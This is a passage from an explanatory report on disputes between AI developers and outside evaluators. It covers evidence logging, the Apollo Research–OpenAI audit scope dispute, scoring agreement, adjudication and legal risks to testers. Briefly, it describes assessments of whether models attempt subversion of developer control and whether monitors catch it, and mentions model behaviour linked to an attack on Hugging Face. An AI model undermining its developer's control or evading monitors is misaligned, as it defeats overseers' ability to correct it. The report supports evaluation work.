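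A complete, numbered log of the newspaper's tests would have settled how many attempts it made. If 20,000 attempts produced the 100 examples, for instance, the success rate was 1 in 200. But people preparing a lawsuit may be allowed to keep their failed attempts private. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a similar case brought by book authors, a magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over their lawyers' test prompts, including unsuccessful ones. A district judge reversed much of that order in August 2024 because the prompts revealed the lawyers' legal thinking. Readers of a nonprofit's report should not accept the same secrecy, since they cannot interpret a success rate without the failed attempts.

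A log would not have settled whether the prompts were fair. Pasting in the start of an article is a sensible test of whether a model has memorized the rest, but few ordinary users write such prompts, so the results are a poor guide to how often those users receive copied text.

OpenAI has since offered figures for ordinary use. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company said in an October 23 brief that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. The expert's count works out to 1.2 per million, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.8. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 120 reproductions daily. The count also depends on how long a passage the expert required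 and on whether the surviving logs are representative. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for the publishers' content.

The court had not ruled on the main copyright question by early November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The publishers' motion covers only the use of articles in training, so the judge might decide it without resolving the old argument about prompts. What users see could still matter elsewhere in the case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sought permission to file a brief arguing that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers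 probably was not.

OpenAI's presentation was selective too. Rijo noted that the company's October 30 post quoted 20 filings in its favor without mentioning any that supported the publishers or the total number filed.

### Apollo Research and the scope of its assessment

In December 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed about what Apollo could examine, before Apollo had any finding to publish. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted "the full scope of our assessment" as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. Faisal (2026) quoted both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety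 Audit*.

OpenAI's November announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, set out four claims for Apollo to assess in two stages:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to "selected" released and unreleased models, checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers.

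Meinke described the full scope, while Chen referred to the initial access. If OpenAI planned to widen the access later, both may have been describing the same offer. The announcement does not settle this, because the word "selected" left OpenAI to choose the models, and the access list covered only the first stage. The announcement was clearer about METR, whose first assessment would cover OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR would have little basis to object later that it saw only one run, and OpenAI could not limit the assessment to part of that run without contradicting the announcement.

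Evidence from one part of one model's training might help assess the first claim, at least for that model, but it could not show what models had done during internal use. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gave a stronger version of the claim about internal use, that models had never attempted subversion in internal deployment. A single unseen episode would make this version false, so checking it requires broad access to monitoring records. In a memo quoted by Faisal, the safety group Nightingale wrote that Apollo had too little access to assess the claims in its assignment, and less than OpenAI had announced. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

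Apollo Research and OpenAI could have prevented much of this dispute by signing and logging a detailed scope before work began. The scope would name the models, training stages, monitoring systems and dates, and specify who decides what happens in the second stage. Either side could propose amendments, with reasons, and readers could compare the final access with the original agreement. The agreement should also specify when the evaluator may complain publicly. Apollo had obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, but Chen objected that Apollo had spoken during negotiations. The record could not force OpenAI to grant more access or establish how much access is enough.

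### Eight common objections

A developer's reply often combines several objections, each of which needs different evidence.

| Objection | Record that bears on it | Does it settle the matter? | What may remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator fabricated the reply | Notarized session, reply signed by the developer, or matching server log | Yes, for the conversations it covers, if the notary is honest | Conversations without such evidence |
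| The evaluator altered the transcript | Hash that an outsider has held since the test | Yes, for later changes | Edits made before hashing |
| It tested the wrong version | Attested measurement, or the test date and the developer's change log | Attestation can; dates usually only narrow it | Whether the change affected the result |
| It used the wrong settings | Settings file and screen recording | It settles which settings the evaluator used | Which settings are the right ones to test |
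| The prompts were unrealistic | All prompts, and a random sample of real conversations | Only narrows it | Whether a rare kind of use still matters |
| The examples were selective | Registered plan, numbered conversations and a second log kept by someone else | Only narrows it | Tests on undisclosed accounts |
| The evaluator misjudged the replies | Scoring guide and transcripts that others can score | Only narrows it | What counts as harm |
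| The developer has already fixed it | Dated change and an outside retest | It can settle the present rate, within a margin | Nothing about the original result, which the fix does not refute |

Northpointe, Amazon and OpenAI did not accuse their critics of inventing results in these disputes, and a list of scores would have helped the ACLU more than notarization. Evaluators who spend their whole budget on notarization may therefore be preparing for the wrong objection. However, these four well-known cases are not a representative sample, and chatbot transcripts are easier to invent than court records.

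Developers face the same questions about their own figures. In September 2026, OpenAI changed some scores in its launch post for its Astra model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the run, and the scaffold (the software around the model). By that standard, a developer cannot dismiss an outside score on a similar test just because its own score is two points better.

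### Agreeing on what counts as harm

When two sides disagree about scoring, they can at least find out where they disagree. Suppose the developer in the invented case scores the nonprofit's 1,000 transcripts without seeing the nonprofit's scores, and marks 25 as harmful, compared with the nonprofit's 62.

```
both mark as harmful:     22
only the nonprofit:       40
only the developer:        3
neither:                 935
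agreement:               (22 + 935) / 1,000 = 0.957
agreement by chance:     0.062 × 0.025 + 0.938 × 0.975 = 0.916
kappa:                   (0.957 - 0.916) / (1 - 0.916) = 0.49
```

The two sides agree on 95.7% of the transcripts, mostly because so many are plainly harmless. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This indicates a substantial difference in judgment.

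The dispute now concerns 43 transcripts. Reading them may show that the disagreement comes down to one rule. Perhaps the developer accepts any reply that ends with a helpline number, even if the reply first explains how to hide an eating disorder. Clinicians, parents and regulators can discuss that rule without knowing cryptography. If nobody changes their mind, the report can give both counts and the rule that explains the difference.

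Psychologists sometimes use adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and state beforehand what each would conclude from the possible results. The nonprofit and the developer could agree on the scoring guide this way before the test, using 50 practice transcripts from an older product.

### Access for a retest

Only the developer can preserve a snapshot of a retired version, so the nonprofit needs an agreement or a law that specifies how long the developer must keep the snapshot, how many test runs outsiders may make and who pays. Without such an agreement or law, a developer can say it could not reproduce a result while preventing anyone else from trying.

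Testers cannot reproduce some harms on the product customers receive. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final checkpoint could not have caught the behavior behind the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo sells evaluation services and would benefit from wider access, but the argument about timing holds no matter who does the testing.

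Evaluators may also need to know what employees knew about a problem. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that none of OpenAI's embedded evaluators had access to its internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. A company has good reasons not to give evaluators unrestricted access to staff messages, which contain personal matters and unrelated secrets. A narrower right to request messages about a specific incident would be easier to defend.

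### A neutral adjudicator

Domain names offer a precedent for settling narrow disputes cheaply. Since 1999, trademark owners have been able to take a complaint to a panel of one or three experts if they believe someone registered a web address in bad faith. The panel decides from written submissions, usually within about two months, and publishes its reasons, though either side can still go to court. The World Intellectual Property Organization charges $1,500 for a case with one panelist and up to five domain names.

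The system works because everyone who registers such a domain accepts the procedure in the contract, and the registrar must carry out the decision. AI developers have made no similar commitment to outside evaluators. They could include one in their access agreements, or a regulator could require it. If an evaluator ran the tests through an ordinary account, the two sides would have to agree on a panel after the dispute began, when at least one might prefer to keep arguing.

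Adjudicators should receive narrow questions. A panel could decide whether the nonprofit followed its plan, whether the filter changed on March 19, and how many of the 43 disputed transcripts meet the published definition of harm. Three panelists who spent 10 minutes on each transcript would need about 22 hours combined. Parents and lawmakers should decide whether a chatbot that gives harmful replies in 6% of such conversations should be available to teenagers. The dispute record should include the panel's decision, its reasons and any dissent. An independent fund should pay the fees so that a small nonprofit can afford to take part.

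### Lawsuits, account bans and dismissals

Accurate evidence does not always protect an evaluator from a lawsuit. The social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the center published reports about hate speech on the site. X accused the center of breaking its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, not of libel, and sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. Because X's claims did not depend on the findings being false, even a perfect record of the evidence would not have been a defense. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was about punishing the center for its speech. He relied partly on a California law that lets defendants end weak lawsuits over public speech early and recover their legal fees. Such protection varies by state.

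Companies can also stop research by closing accounts. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. A chatbot developer could do the same to testers who pose as teenagers, and its terms of service would probably allow this. If the developer closed the accounts after conversation 640, the nonprofit could log the interruption but could not complete its plan.

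In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that researchers who create fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination do not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. The decision does not bind other courts, and companies can still ban accounts or sue for breach of contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, asks AI developers to promise not to sue over good-faith safety research and to protect researchers' accounts from suspension, with independent review of who qualifies.

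A log could help an evaluator show good faith, because it records the dates of the test plan and the warning to the developer. But the same records could hurt the evaluator in court. If a tester wrote "we need a bigger number" in the working notes, the developer's lawyers might obtain the note and read it to a jury.

Employees who help outside evaluators risk their jobs. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had acted within the company's norms and that two of them dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging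 Face attack, while OpenAI was still developing its policies for such work. The three also warned that colleagues no longer knew what was allowed.

OpenAI answered that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). When Nolan wrote, the public did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom, so outsiders could not judge who was right. Dated versions of OpenAI's rules would at least have shown what the company allowed on the day of each message. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

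Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said on social media that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns within the company. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organizations, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. A broad protection would let employees hand trade secrets to any group that said it worked on safety. But when a company invites evaluators in, the contract could name the subjects that staff may discuss with them and forbid retaliation for honest answers.

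### Hashed records in court

Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has let a party authenticate a copy of electronic data with a certificate from a qualified person, instead of calling a witness. According to the official notes to the rule, that person would normally check that the copy has the same hash as the original. The other side receives notice and can challenge the certificate. If the certificate stands, the other side can still object that the evidence is irrelevant or is hearsay, an out-of-court statement used to prove that what it asserts is true.

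Suppose a family suing the developer in the invented case wants to use the nonprofit's evidence. An expert could certify that the transcripts match the hashes from March. To show that the chatbot wrote the replies, the family would also need a tester's testimony, a notary's signature or the developer's logs. The replies would probably not be hearsay, because the family would use them to show what the chatbot told users, not to prove that its advice was true. But to rely on the 6.2% figure in the nonprofit's report, the family would normally need an expert witness who can defend the sample and the scoring guide under cross-examination.

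Other laws also separate the integrity of a record from the truth of its contents. Vermont law presumes that a properly certified blockchain record is authentic, but expressly does not presume that its contents are true. European Union law presumes that a timestamp from a provider that meets official standards has an accurate date and that the data have not changed. A free Bitcoin timestamp does not get that presumption, though courts can still consider it, so a European evaluator might want both kinds of timestamp.

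Chinese courts have more experience with blockchain evidence. In a 2018 copyright case, the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted web pages whose hashes a company had placed on public blockchains. It also examined the company's independence and how its software had captured the pages. Rules from 2021 let courts presume that data have not changed since they were recorded on a blockchain, but the opposing party can still argue that the data were false when recorded.

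### When technical proof makes a weak finding look strong

Suppose a campaign group picks ten prompts that it expects to produce harmful replies, gets eight such replies, and publishes the transcripts with hashes, timestamps and witness signatures. A headline might then read "80% of replies harmful, cryptographic audit confirms." Even if the prompts had been chosen at random, the 95% interval would run from about 49% to 94%. Because the group handpicked them, the 80% figure is almost no evidence of how often harmful replies occur in ordinary use, however secure the log is.

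Trust in computer records has contributed to serious injustice. Between 1999 and 2015, UK prosecutors charged more than 900 people who ran local post offices, often relying on an accounting system called Horizon that showed money missing. English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone produced evidence that they hadn't, and the defendants had little access to information about Horizon's faults. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in the system could create false shortfalls. Hashing the accounts could have shown whether anyone changed them later, but not whether the original figures were correct.

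Visible proof can also make people too suspicious of evidence that lacks it. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues showed people social media posts with information about the origin and editing of the images and videos. The information helped them doubt deceptive posts, but when it was incomplete, they also became more suspicious of honest ones. People could similarly distrust a parent's genuine screenshot when they see it beside a company's signed report.

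Publishers can reduce both risks by replacing the word "verified" with a statement of what somebody checked. For the nonprofit's report, the label might read, "These transcripts have not changed since March 10, 2026. Nobody outside the nonprofit has checked the scoring." The developer's rerun should carry an equally specific label, because a hash of its 1,000 replies would not show how many times the developer ran the test before getting a result of 4.
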